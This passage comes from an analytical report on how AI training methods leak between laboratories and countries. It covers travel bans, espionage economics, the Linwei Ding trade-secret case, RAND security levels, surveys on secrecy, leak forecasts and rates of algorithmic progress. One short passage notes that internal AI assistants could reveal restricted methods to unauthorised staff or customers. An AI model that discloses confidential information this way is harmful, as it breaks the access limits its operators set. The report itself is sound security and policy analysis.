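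Chinese officials also worried about losing whole companies. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while it investigated.

New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who might endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for a short holiday. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, summarises that report and notes that it describes an approval requirement, not a complete ban. The account of who needs approval still depends on anonymous sources, although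 the rules themselves are published.

These limits should slow the spread of Chinese methods abroad through people like Yao Xingcheng, but they may also make it harder for China to bring researchers home. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that returns to China might now be "one way journeys". A researcher in California who is considering a job in Beijing has to weigh the chance of being unable to leave again. Young engineers in China who want an international career have a reason to go abroad early, before they know anything the government would want to protect.

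### Contact without a move

Researchers also exchange methods without changing jobs, at conferences, in messages between former classmates and on visits. These contacts leave few dated records, but joint papers show how long the links can last. AlShebli and colleagues found that among scientists who moved from the United States to China, 57% of papers had an American co-author just after the move, and about 36% still did a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share of papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 45% to 51% over the same period.

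Researchers often have contact with a country's institutions before they move there, too. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* examines well-known scientists, mostly outside AI, who went back to China. Gao, a specialist in the mechanics of materials, left posts at Brown University and in Singapore for Tsinghua University in January 2024, after about 40 years abroad. He and the others had worked with Chinese institutions for years before they returned, and some had held posts both in China and abroad. A famous researcher's methods can therefore reach a country long before the researcher takes a job there.

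University scientists are free to discuss their work, while staff at commercial laboratories have signed agreements not to. Staff who break these agreements can most easily pass on short insights, such as the Chinchilla rule. Requiring researchers to get travel permits may prevent them from talking over dinner at a conference, but they can still talk by phone.

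## Theft, breaches and accidental leaks

Researchers who change jobs or meet at conferences mostly pass on knowledge lawfully, whereas theft involves taking secrets that an employer has a legal right to keep. The effect of theft is harder to measure than the effects of the other channels, because successful thieves keep quiet and their victims may never notice. Economists have one good measurement, based on spy records left behind by a state that collapsed.

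### What spying was worth to East Germany

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated what East Germany gained from its informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. Their data, from the East German foreign intelligence service, cover all the information these informants provided. For each sector of the economy, the economists compared the information received with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany.

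They measured the gap in total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output that a sector gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. The textbook formula is

A = Y / (K^α L^(1−α)),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is the weight given to capital. If two countries use the same machines and the same number of workers, and one produces twice as much, its TFP is twice as high. The difference reflects better methods, among other things, so TFP is a reasonable place to look for the effect of stolen know-how.

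East German sectors that received more information from espionage closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German productivity was half the West German level, it would have been about 43% without spying. By this estimate, two decades of spying raised East German productivity by about 15% relative to the West, or roughly 0.7% a year.

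The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, says the gap would have been 9.5% bigger without espionage. If the gap means West German productivity divided by East German, espionage would have lowered that ratio by about 8.7%, two-thirds of the published effect. The economists got similar results using output per worker, which does not require estimating the capital stock.

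"Industrial Espionage and Productivity", a study of East German spying on West Germany, found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit. This fits the idea that one sentence about scaling can be worth more than thousands of lines of code. The benefit was also largest in sectors already close to the West German frontier. Leading Chinese laboratories, four to six months behind American ones in 2026, are in roughly that position, while a country with no large models of its own would gain much less.

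The 15% figure does not apply directly to AI. East Germany had little legal access to Western technology, so its spies often supplied what it could not buy or read about. A Chinese laboratory can read papers, download models and train its own models on rivals' outputs, so stolen information adds only what those channels miss. On the other hand, AI methods improve far faster than factory methods did, so a few months' head start is worth more.

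East Germany also chose which industries' technology to steal. If it favored industries it was already investing in heavily, some of them might have caught up anyway. Comparing sectors removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole economy, but does not by itself remove the effect of this choice. Even with the espionage, East Germany did not catch up with the West.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

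The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, an engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. About three weeks after the uploads began, a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still working for Google.

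The files concerned infrastructure, not methods for training models. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secret, which cover the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems for using Nvidia-style graphics chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Nothing in the list resembles the Chinchilla rule or a recipe for a reasoning model. Chip designs fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, although software that gets more training out of the same chips comes close to it.

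Much of this material would be hard to use elsewhere. Details of a TPU's internal instructions help only someone who has TPUs or wants to build a similar chip. The software for coordinating large clusters is more useful to a rival, and Zhisuan proposed to build such software. One of its documents said of Google's platform for ten thousand chips, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google took 19 months to discover the main theft. Its security software logged transfers out of its network, and it restricted these secrets to employees who needed them, but it noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him, he said he wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then searched its logs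 of his network activity and found the previous year's uploads.

Nineteen months is as long as the slowest replication period in the earlier timelines. If Ding had taken a short training insight and passed it on, a competitor could have used it in several generations of models before Google discovered the theft.

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2025 the government replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages and that his conviction was the first for AI-related economic espionage.

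On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the economic espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence was insufficient, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so. The seven counts covered the period of the uploads, but most of the signs that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state came later. In November 2023 he showed colleagues a presentation that cited government AI policy, and in December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme. The trial also did not show that any of his colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

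Ding's convictions on the seven theft counts stand. In June Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Each count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding and the Justice Department are both appealing, and the department wants the espionage counts reinstated.

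The court never had to decide whether the secrets reached anyone else. Ding argued before the trial that he could not be guilty of espionage because he had not disclosed them, but Courthouse News reports that Chhabria rejected this reading of the law. There is little public evidence on whether the secrets reached others. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but no public account names a model that anyone trained with it. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

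In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up programme) and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, while the indictment says that Ding signed 7% of the company over to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

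### Other breaches and leaks

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It is not publicly known whether the stolen discussions included anything a rival could use, or how OpenAI could be sure who had read them.

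Data suppliers that recruit experts to write training problems also know part of a laboratory's training method, including what data it buys and how it wants answers graded. Mercor, which recruits experts for several leading laboratories, disclosed a breach in the spring of 2026, and *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with the company.

Other cases have involved only US companies or exposed information to every country at once. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant. The code contained no model weights, but it showed how Anthropic builds a *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. RAND counts harnesses as algorithmic insights, and developers anywhere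 in the world could read this one the same day.

| Case | What got out | From taking to discovery | Sign that it helped a foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip designs and data-centre software | 19 months from the first upload | Used to promote his own start-up; no known model |
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Employees' discussions of its technology | A few months at most | None public |
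| Former xAI engineer, 2025 | Files about Grok, according to xAI | Weeks | None; the alleged destination was American |
| Mercor, 2026 | Supplier's data, possibly including training material | Not clear | None public |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code of a harness | Hours | Available to all; nobody has measured a gain |

None of these five cases is known to have given a foreign laboratory a training method that it then used in a model. The two long delays, before Google discovered the theft and before the public learned of OpenAI's case, are more informative than the short ones. Anthropic's mistake, for example, was public from the moment it happened, so it was likely to be found quickly.

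### The thefts that leave no record

The lack of a proven transfer is weak evidence that none has happened, because successful thefts are the least likely to be recorded. Ding attracted attention by speaking in public. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China and gone "on a marketing spree". An intelligence service that obtained a training recipe would have no reason to pitch it to investors.

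A theft appears in court records only if the victim notices and reports it and prosecutors find enough evidence that they can show in public. In OpenAI's case, the company noticed but decided not to report it. Legal categories also depend on what the thief intended rather than what the recipient learned. Ding's theft is no longer economic espionage in law, but that doesn't change any use Chinese engineers may have made of the files.

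East Germany is an exception because its intelligence service recorded what it received, so historians did not have to rely on victims noticing the thefts. No comparable archive is available for countries whose intelligence records are still secret, so nobody can say whether the known AI cases are most of the total or a tiny part of it.

The dates of foreign copies offer a rough check for theft. A laboratory that stole a method early could have a working version before outsiders knew the method worked, and none of the foreign copies in the earlier timelines appeared that early. But a laboratory could also hold a stolen method back until its owner announced it, which would look like a quick replication. The dates can therefore rule out only open, early use of stolen methods.

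### What RAND's experts thought feasible

Security specialists can estimate which thefts are possible without proof that they have occurred. In May 2025 RAND held a workshop in San Francisco for its study of algorithmic insights, with ten experts attending in person and ten contributing remotely. The experts considered 44 ways of obtaining an insight without permission and judged which of five classes of adversary could carry out each. The classes range from one amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

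The experts rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker. These sources include spies and bribed staff, but also former employees and people who say too much at a conference. Even an amateur can use the last two, since overhearing a useful remark takes neither money nor skill. The experts thought tampering with hardware before it reaches a laboratory was much harder for the two weakest classes.

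These ratings look more precise than they are, because each expert only gave a yes or no on whether an attack was feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score shows that most of the experts thought the attack could work, but not how easy it would be or how often anyone tries it. An attack that all 20 experts thought barely possible would score higher than one that 15 thought certain to succeed and five thought impossible.

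The experts also worried that AI systems could leak information. An internal coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal a restricted method to an employee without permission to see it. Similarly, a model trained on a laboratory's confidential documents may reveal their contents to customers.

Security experts disagreed most about physical protection. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted that the rooms were worth the money. Both supporters and critics of high security in general accepted that it was costly and that it was needed to stop the strongest attackers.

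### What secrecy costs the laboratory that keeps it

RAND defines five security levels for insights, one for each class of adversary, and each level adds to the one before. Insights are hard to secure because they can exist in several forms. The report gives the example of a training recipe, which exists as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads, so securing only the code leaves the other two unprotected. The table lists RAND's measures for each level and the effects they would probably have on a team working on such a recipe, which are inferred from the measures.

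| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on work on the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring software on important computers | Almost none |
| 2 | Individual professionals who try their luck | Sharing only with teams that need the recipe; encrypted channels; formal exit procedures | Little; other teams have to ask before they can reuse an idea |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Formal compartments; no personal devices; checks on unusual behaviour | Noticeable; approvals and separate systems slow down everyday sharing |
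| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Computers cut off from outside networks; two people to open the most sensitive files; limits on travel and remote work; no coding assistants that run elsewhere | Severe; staff work in fixed places with fewer tools |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | No one belongs to two of the most secret compartments; no remote work on insights; possibly housing on site | Extreme; the people who know different parts of the recipe may not compare notes |

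The rule against belonging to two compartments especially hinders AI research, because improvements often come from combining ideas from different parts of a system. For example, DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's error during training to the expert layers. If the people in one compartment had known how the training was going and those in another had known how the layers worked, the engineers who saw the jumps could not have looked for the cause themselves.

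RAND does not estimate how much the security measures would slow research. As a rough illustration, if they slowed a laboratory's research by 20%, it would lose 2.4 months of progress in a year. Improved methods that would normally have tripled its effective compute in that year would instead multiply it by about 2.4. The measures would lengthen the laboratory's lead only if they set rivals back by more than 2.4 months over the same year.

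Strict security that slows a laboratory's research might be worthwhile for a method that leaves no trace in a finished product, such as a better way of cleaning data, since theft or a departing employee could be the only way for a rival to learn it. It is less likely to be worthwhile for a method that becomes visible on release. Even if OpenAI had guarded its reasoning recipe perfectly, the fastest Chinese companies would probably still have had their own versions within months. The slowdown also affects everything else the laboratory is working on, including methods that no one was trying to steal.

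Tight security can also drive researchers to rivals, causing the kind of loss it is meant to prevent. Level 4 includes reviews of employees' social media posts, requirements to report certain personal relationships, and limits on foreign travel. These resemble the controls that the Chinese government has placed on some AI staff.

Ding's case shows that RAND's lower security levels offer limited protection. Google already used software to detect data leaving its network, a measure that RAND adds only at level 3, and still missed the uploads for 19 months. A company can check its logs more carefully with little burden on researchers. Levels 4 and 5 need shielded buildings, vetted staff and perhaps government help, and RAND warns that some of this takes years to arrange. A laboratory that started now would probably finish after many of its current secrets were widely known.

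## Surveys and insiders' estimates of how long secrets last

Economists have asked companies how long secrets usually last, because too few leaks reach court for cases to show this. Nobody has published a systematic survey of AI laboratories, so the baseline comes from other industries, and the figures for AI are individuals' estimates and forecasts.

### How soon rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021), in *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, describe his sample as random, drawn from firms in 13 major manufacturing industries that did a lot of research and development. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how a new product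 or process worked within about a year. For an AI laboratory, the 12 to 18 months would be the time rivals took to learn that it was working on reasoning models, and the year would be the time they took to learn the details of how it trained them.

Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen analysed a 2014 survey that asked similar questions of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, Belgium. Of 423 firms that did R&D, 65% said that important R&D decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said that someone had imitated their products or processes in the past ten years. The 82 firms that could date the leak said it took 14.9 months on average. The 97 that could date the imitation said it came an average of 19 months after launch. Leaks were apparently not much faster than in Mansfield's day, despite the internet.

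These averages are rough. In trial interviews, managers could easily say whether a leak had happened but struggled to estimate how long it took. The averages also leave out firms whose secrets never leaked, so the typical secret probably lasted longer than 15 months. But firms can date only the leaks they notice, and they may notice them late.

### Whether secrecy works

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 R&D executives in 130 lines of business. They rated how well different methods protected an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The table gives their average scores.

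| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Gaining production experience quickly | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The executives rated secrecy as more effective for processes than for products, probably because a company can hide what happens in its factory but has to give customers its product. In AI, the process is the training method and the product is the model, so the survey suggests that a laboratory can protect its training method better than anything a user can see, as OpenAI found with o1. The executives still rated being first as more effective than secrecy for both processes and products.

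The executives also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology. On average, they rated doing their own R&D the most effective and talking to the innovator's employees the least. But executives in 43 of the 130 industries, which the economists grouped together for their similar answers, rated hiring the innovator's researchers the most effective way to learn about a new process. AI probably belongs with these industries, because so much of its know-how is tacit.

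Levin and colleagues also measured something close to the replication period, the time a company would need to copy a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major new process without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and less than a year in 22. For an ordinary new process, it was less than a year in 74. Rivals took two to seven months to match or come close to GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1, which is fast by these standards for major advances. But those are famous cases, and the copies counted even if they won no customers.

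A later survey found that companies had come to rely on secrecy much more. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. Respondents estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had protected effectively, instead of using the seven-point scale, which people can interpret differently. Secrecy and being first each protected just over half of new products. For new processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective method.

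To compare this with the Levin survey, Cohen and colleagues ranked the methods in the 33 industries that both surveys covered, using only the large firms from their own. In the earlier survey, secrecy was not among the top two ways to protect a new product in any of these industries. By 1994 it was among the top two in 24 of them. The different questions could explain part of the change. But companies in Japan rated secrecy among the least effective methods when asked the same questions, so the wording alone doesn't lead companies to favor secrecy. The researchers don't know what caused the rise.

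Neither survey shows how long a secret lasts. A company might call secrecy effective because it hid a method for ten years, or because it hid one for six months and that was long enough to win the market. The percentage of innovations protected also doesn't measure their value. As Cohen and colleagues note, a form of protection that covers only a tenth of a firm's innovations may protect nine-tenths of their value.

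### Two and a half months of foresight

The best-known estimate for AI comes from the Redwood Research essay of May 2026, in which Buck estimated how much an outsider misses. He compared having the private information that comes with a job at a frontier company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know in n months, including rumours. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5.

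The evidence for this is informal. Buck says the figure is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked. He is unsure of the number and would like someone to do a proper survey. The figure also depends on how much a person already hears from insiders. Buck is well connected and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information, so a less connected person would learn more from the same job.

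More importantly, he counts only information that helps to make AI go well. He thinks the most useful private knowledge is how companies train models to behave safely and what goes wrong when they do, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do. He ranks algorithms and architecture last because he thinks no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). A rival would value the same information very differently. DeepSeek, for example, might gain a great deal from a form of attention that halves the cost of running a model, even if Buck considered it worthless for his purposes.

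Even for the information it covers, 2.5 months is not the average life of a secret, because an employee learns one company's secrets while the crystal ball covers every company. Suppose four equally interesting companies each hide their discoveries for ten months. An employee at one of them knows about ten months of discoveries that outsiders don't. A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead shows 2.5 months of discoveries from each of the four, also ten months in total. In this simplified example, 2.5 months of foresight is consistent with secrets that last four times as long.

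Buck expects the advantage to shrink at first because competition now pushes companies to release finished models sooner than OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model, but it still published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

He thinks the advantage could grow sharply once AI systems speed up research. A company that is clearly ahead would have less reason to release its best models, and might instead sell finished applications that reveal little about the model underneath. Each month of delay would also put outsiders further behind. If the delay doubled to five months while research ran four times as fast, an outsider would be behind by 20 months of progress at today's pace. Laws could counteract this. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use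 internally.

### The warning of June 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much more alarming prediction in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner expected the breakthroughs to come from reinforcement learning, models that learn by playing against themselves, and model-written training data.

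He argued that American laboratories would by default be years ahead of Chinese ones if they could keep their secrets, and that this lead could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He estimated that better methods raise efficiency roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about two years and a hundredfold gain about four, not counting other improvements that he thought would add to the lead.

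Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect these secrets if they tried. Thousands of people had access to them, but he guessed that only dozens needed to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it all away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company, unlike a trading firm, has to let customers, including rivals, use its models.

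The deadline passed in June 2026, so parts of the prediction can now be checked. Reinforcement learning, one of the methods he named, produced reasoning models, and Chinese companies had their own well before the deadline. But there is no public evidence that they got the method through a leak. His description of weak security has more support, since Google took 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's main theft.

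In 2026, Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones, not years behind. If their methods were also four to six months behind, Aschenbrenner's threefold yearly gain would make the American advantage in methods worth a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in compute, far below 10. The gap could be small because the secrets leaked, as he had predicted, or because Chinese laboratories found the methods themselves or made up for them by distillation.

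### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake human researchers. One of its supporting papers, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how well the leading American and Chinese companies, which the scenario calls OpenBrain and DeepCent, would be protected against theft over time. It adapts RAND's security levels to rate the protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets separately.

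In the scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027. The theft cuts the American lead, which puts pressure on the United States to keep developing AI despite signs that its models are not safe. That date has not arrived, and no known breach is reported to have given a foreign state the weights of a leading American model. The scenario also has China only a few months behind as AI approaches superhuman ability. The lag in 2026 fits that so far, but it would also fit many other scenarios.

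Outsiders can't easily check the security ratings, because companies don't publish enough about their defences. Estimating how long a secret will last from a rating also requires knowing how often attackers try to get it. If a foreign agency had a constant 5% chance each month of obtaining a secret, the secret would last 20 months on average. If the agency never tried, the secret would last until someone else discovered it, even with the same defences.

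### Why the numbers don't compare

The estimates range from 2.5 months to three years, but they disagree less than this suggests because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield, decisions | A firm decides to develop something | Rivals know of the decision | 12 to 18 months |
| Mansfield, workings | The new product or process exists | Rivals know how it works | About a year |
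| Levin and colleagues, major unpatented process | A rival sets out to copy it | The copy affects the market | One to three years in most industries |
| Buck | None; compares the value of two kinds of information | None | 2.5 months |
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | Key breakthroughs leak to China | By June 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | China steals the top American model | Early 2027 |

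Mansfield's figure for the workings of a product is closest to the concealment period, but it is stricter, because outsiders often learn that an AI method works long before they know how. The time to copy in Levin's survey is closer to the replication period. The two forecasts give dates for an event, so they don't estimate how long a secret lasts. A theft in June 2026 would have met Aschenbrenner's deadline whether the method had been invented that May or kept secret for two years. The experts at RAND's workshop judged which thefts were feasible, not how long secrets last.

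### What a proper survey would ask

A survey of how AI methods spread would start with methods that are already public, such as the Chinchilla rule and the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. It would ask people at the laboratory that invented each method when it first worked, and people at other laboratories when they first heard of it, how they heard, and when they had their own version. The answers would give the concealment period, the replication period and the channel. The Flemish managers' trouble with timing suggests that researchers should tie the questions to events people remember, for example by asking whether they knew about a method before a particular model came out.

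It would also have to count methods that are still secret, which the timelines of individual methods could not include. Respondents could report how many such methods their laboratory has and how old they are, without describing them. Researchers could then estimate the monthly rate at which secrets get out:

rate = number of secrets that got out / total months that all the secrets were kept.

Suppose a laboratory had ten secret methods, of which five leaked after six months and five are still secret after 24. The ten methods were kept secret for a total of 5 × 6 + 5 × 24 = 150 months, so the leak rate is 5 in 150, or one in 30 each month. If that rate is constant, the average secret lasts 30 months, five times as long as the leaked methods lasted.

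The survey should ask how much compute each method saves, so that a major secret doesn't count the same as a minor one. It should also ask separately about methods a rival would want and information a safety researcher would want, since Buck's 2.5-month figure covers only the latter.

Getting honest answers would be the hardest part. Levin and colleagues encouraged executives to cooperate by asking about their industry in general, so nobody had to reveal their own company's practices. That approach protects respondents less in a field with only a handful of leading companies, where even a date could identify the laboratory. An independent body could collect the answers and publish only combined figures. Staff would still know only about the projects they had access to. Chinese researchers, some of whom now need official approval to travel abroad, might also be reluctant to tell a foreign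 survey when their laboratory first got a method to work.

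## How long an algorithmic lead can stay hidden or decisive

Surveys and insiders measure a lead in months. How much a month matters depends on how fast methods improve, since a laboratory using last year's methods is at little disadvantage if this year's are hardly better. Researchers usually express this speed as the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

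### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They treated better algorithms as equivalent to extra parameters and training text, and estimated how fast those extras grew. The compute needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8.4), or 2.7, each year. People usually round this to 3. The estimate covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

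Epoch AI's team found a factor of about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses test scores instead of text prediction. They assume that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability on their common scale, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, and got 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The value of k comes from only 12 models, and the three Llama generations give very different answers when used alone: 5, 4 and 20.

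*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, he measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

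Single models can distort these trends. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but that difference doesn't reflect a week of progress. A reader objected that newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks, and Scher agreed that this was an important limitation. He expects a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

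Scher measured *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Followers know that the level is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs, so catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier, where a laboratory has nobody to copy. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. When two countries have equal chips, one's lead over the other depends on the rate of progress at the frontier.

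| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main training run, judged by text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, judged by many benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Cheapest model to reach an existing score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates. Its author, who worked on the threefold estimate, now guesses tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and suggests that his guess could easily change. The threefold estimate assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

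He also suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. If he is right, part of any lead lies in datasets, which a rival cannot rebuild from a paper or a downloaded model.

### What a lag is worth with equal chips

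Suppose methods multiply efficiency by g each year. After t months, the leader's efficiency is g^(t/12) times what it was at the start. A rival whose methods are L months old has g^((t − L)/12). If both have the same chips, the leader's advantage in effective compute is the ratio of the two:

advantage = g^(L/12).

The t cancels out, so a constant lag gives a constant advantage. The table uses three method lags. Four months is roughly the time from o1-preview to R1, seven months is how long rivals took to match GPT-3 or come close to AlphaFold 2, and 14 months adds at least ten months of secrecy at OpenAI to the four-month lag.

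| Method lag | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 14 months | 1.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 14.7 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3) and two countries have 100,000 chips each, the one seven months ahead could do work that would take its rival 190,000 chips. Only the 14-month lag at the highest growth rate gives the leader more than a tenfold advantage. Tenfold is roughly Anthropic's advantage in compute spending over MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

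The formula probably overstates the advantage from a few secrets, because it assumes that the rival is behind in everything. If the leader hides one method, its advantage is only what that method saves, often less than a factor of two. Savings from several methods also don't simply multiply. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A rival may also have its own secrets, which would offset some of the leader's advantage.

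A cap on chips would also change g. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of about 1.5 a year, which the table includes as a low scenario. It is not a forecast, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were far smaller than any proposed cap would allow.

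*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this idea. In one of its models, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so progress stops if compute stays fixed. Researchers would then have reason to look for methods that do more with small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Better data might also keep raising capability. The Epoch AI essay notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this more to data than to methods that need scale. A cap would therefore probably lower g, but nobody has measured by how much.

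### Why benchmark lags are a poor substitute

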